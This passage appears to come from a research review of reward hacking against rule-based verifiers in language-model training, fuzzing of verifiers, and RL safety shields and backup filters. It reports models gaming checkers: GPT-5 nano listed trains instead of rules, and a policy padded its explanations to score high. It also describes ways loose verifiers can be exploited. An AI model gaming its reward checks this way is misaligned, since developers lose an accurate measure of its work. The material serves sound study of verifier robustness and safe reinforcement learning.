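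The researchers caught answers that merely listed trains by name by renaming the trains and running each rule again. A rule such as "has a red car" still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. GPT-5 nano had used this shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest problems, and GPT-5 on one. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but used it on more than 80 of 1,000 problems at its highest.

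Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training against verifiers, since GPT-4o and other models without such training never took it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and two OLMo models that did have such training never took the shortcut either. They got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. With the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

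Renaming closes only one loophole. A model could still describe each eastbound train in full detail, and those descriptions would still work after renaming even though they aren't a general rule.

Gupta and Joshi list other rule-based checkers with false positives. One maths checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. On 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a program searching for faults found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

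Policies don't always exploit such weaknesses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and false positives did not grow over 800 steps. The model may have had no simple way to produce the bugs that the tests missed.

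### Testing a verifier before training against it

Developers can look for a verifier's faults before a policy has a chance to find them. Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, means feeding a program many odd inputs and looking for bad behaviour. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzed verifiers for maths, tool use and code. A generator made answers with known faults, such as a correct number in the working followed by a wrong final answer. Ray then ran a loose verifier and a strict one on each answer and examined the answers that only the loose one accepted.

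The loose maths verifier treated the first number it found as the answer, and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. The loose code verifier accepted 55 of 100 faulty programs. This fell to 26 when Ray stopped it from accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero with hidden tests. A simple search that received only the loose maths verifier's rewards found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

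Ray planted these bugs deliberately, so the rates don't show how common they are in practice. But math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers in the test. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, and some developers might accept such answers. Another tool rejected all 80 faulty inputs, but it couldn't parse any of them, so this result doesn't show that it can detect faults. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many inputs the verifier could read and how many correct answers it rejected.

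Fuzzing finds faults but doesn't show how much harm they will do in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measures that harm using a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. In the task, a model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the facts that decided it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out every minimal set of facts that settles each decision. The program penalises explanations that leave out relevant facts or add irrelevant ones.

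The researchers trained a small language model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against deliberately damaged versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Missing one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
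| Misreads each fact 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the reasons are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier in the last row didn't penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight facts when three determined the decision. The score this verifier gave reached 0.940 in the first of the two runs. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model nearly always got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the model's answers earned the same reward, so it learned nothing.

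The verifier that missed an access rule did little harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training depends on comparisons within a group. The paper therefore recommends measuring how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. This rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision and 21% for the one that allowed padding. At the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did more damage than ones that scored them too harshly.

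The noise results are an exception to the rule that random errors only slow learning. With ten facts to read, a 15% error rate per fact affects about 80% of explanations, and both models ended up worse than they started. When the researchers repeated the padding experiment with other software and models, the true score was still lower than with the exact verifier in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Five attempts to explain the difference failed.

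Much of this evidence is narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false positives in actual training, each on one task or a few models. No defence had worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

### Rules that override a policy

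Rules can also restrict a policy's actions instead of scoring them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a "shield" that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. In its example, a policy tries to save energy while controlling a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

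A rule that closes the valve at 99 litres would act too late if the valve had only just opened. The shield therefore allows for the worst case. Opening the valve could add 6 litres in three seconds if nobody uses any water, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

In general, a program computes the set $W$ of states from which the system can stay safe whatever happens next. In state $s$, the shield allows the actions

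$$\{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

The shield can give the policy this list to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the policy then never breaks the stated rules, during training or afterwards, and that the shield forbids only actions that could lead to a violation. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it applies even to a neural network that nobody understands.

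The shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces dangerous actions and the policy gets the reward for the replacement action, the policy may never learn to avoid the dangerous ones. If operators then switch off the shield because there have been no accidents, the policy could cause one.

The proof also depends on an accurate description of the tank. If a new pump can add 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would have followed its rules correctly, much as MCAS did. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise warns that a shielded policy in a system that can't observe everything may break its rules if the shield's model doesn't match reality.

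Learning the model from data creates a similar risk. Suppose a robot has crossed a wet floor 100 times without slipping. A shield based only on the observed rate would treat slipping as impossible, although 100 crossings are too few to rule it out. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds a shield that is safe for a range of models, chosen so that the range contains the true model with a stated probability. As more data narrows the range, the shield can permit more actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates its shield during training. In an aircraft task, its policy earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk.

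Even with a perfect model, a shield enforces only the rules it is given. The tank's rules cover its level and its valve but not its temperature, so a policy rewarded for saving energy could leave the water cold, and the shield would not block it.

### Backup controllers and needless braking

Computing every safe state is often impractical for a car or a drone, but a filter with a backup controller doesn't have to. Before each step, the filter simulates the policy's next action followed by a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. If the simulation ends safely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. As long as the predictions are right and the system starts in a state the backup can handle, a safe manoeuvre is always available.

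*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods and explains why these filters often intervene needlessly. A filter tests whether the backup would be safe, even if the policy's own plan is safe without it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 45 metres behind a parked truck, and its policy is about to move into an empty lane. The backup is to brake at 5 m/s², which would stop the car in 40 metres. If the filter checks every half second, the car will be only 35 metres from the truck at the next check, too close to stop in time. The filter therefore brakes now, although the lane change would have been safe.

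The gatekeeper method reduces this problem by testing how long the car can follow its policy before it needs the backup. In the example, it would find that the car could change lanes for three seconds and then brake safely in the empty lane, so it would let the policy continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy continue in every state where the simpler method does, and sometimes in others. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) similarly checks the policy's own path alongside several backups.

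A filter can also intervene less overall by acting early, since a small correction now may avoid a large one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate how much a filter will have to intervene later. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, using these estimates cut the average intervention by about half. The network only influences which safe action the filter picks, so under the paper's assumptions a bad estimate can cause unnecessary corrections but not a collision.
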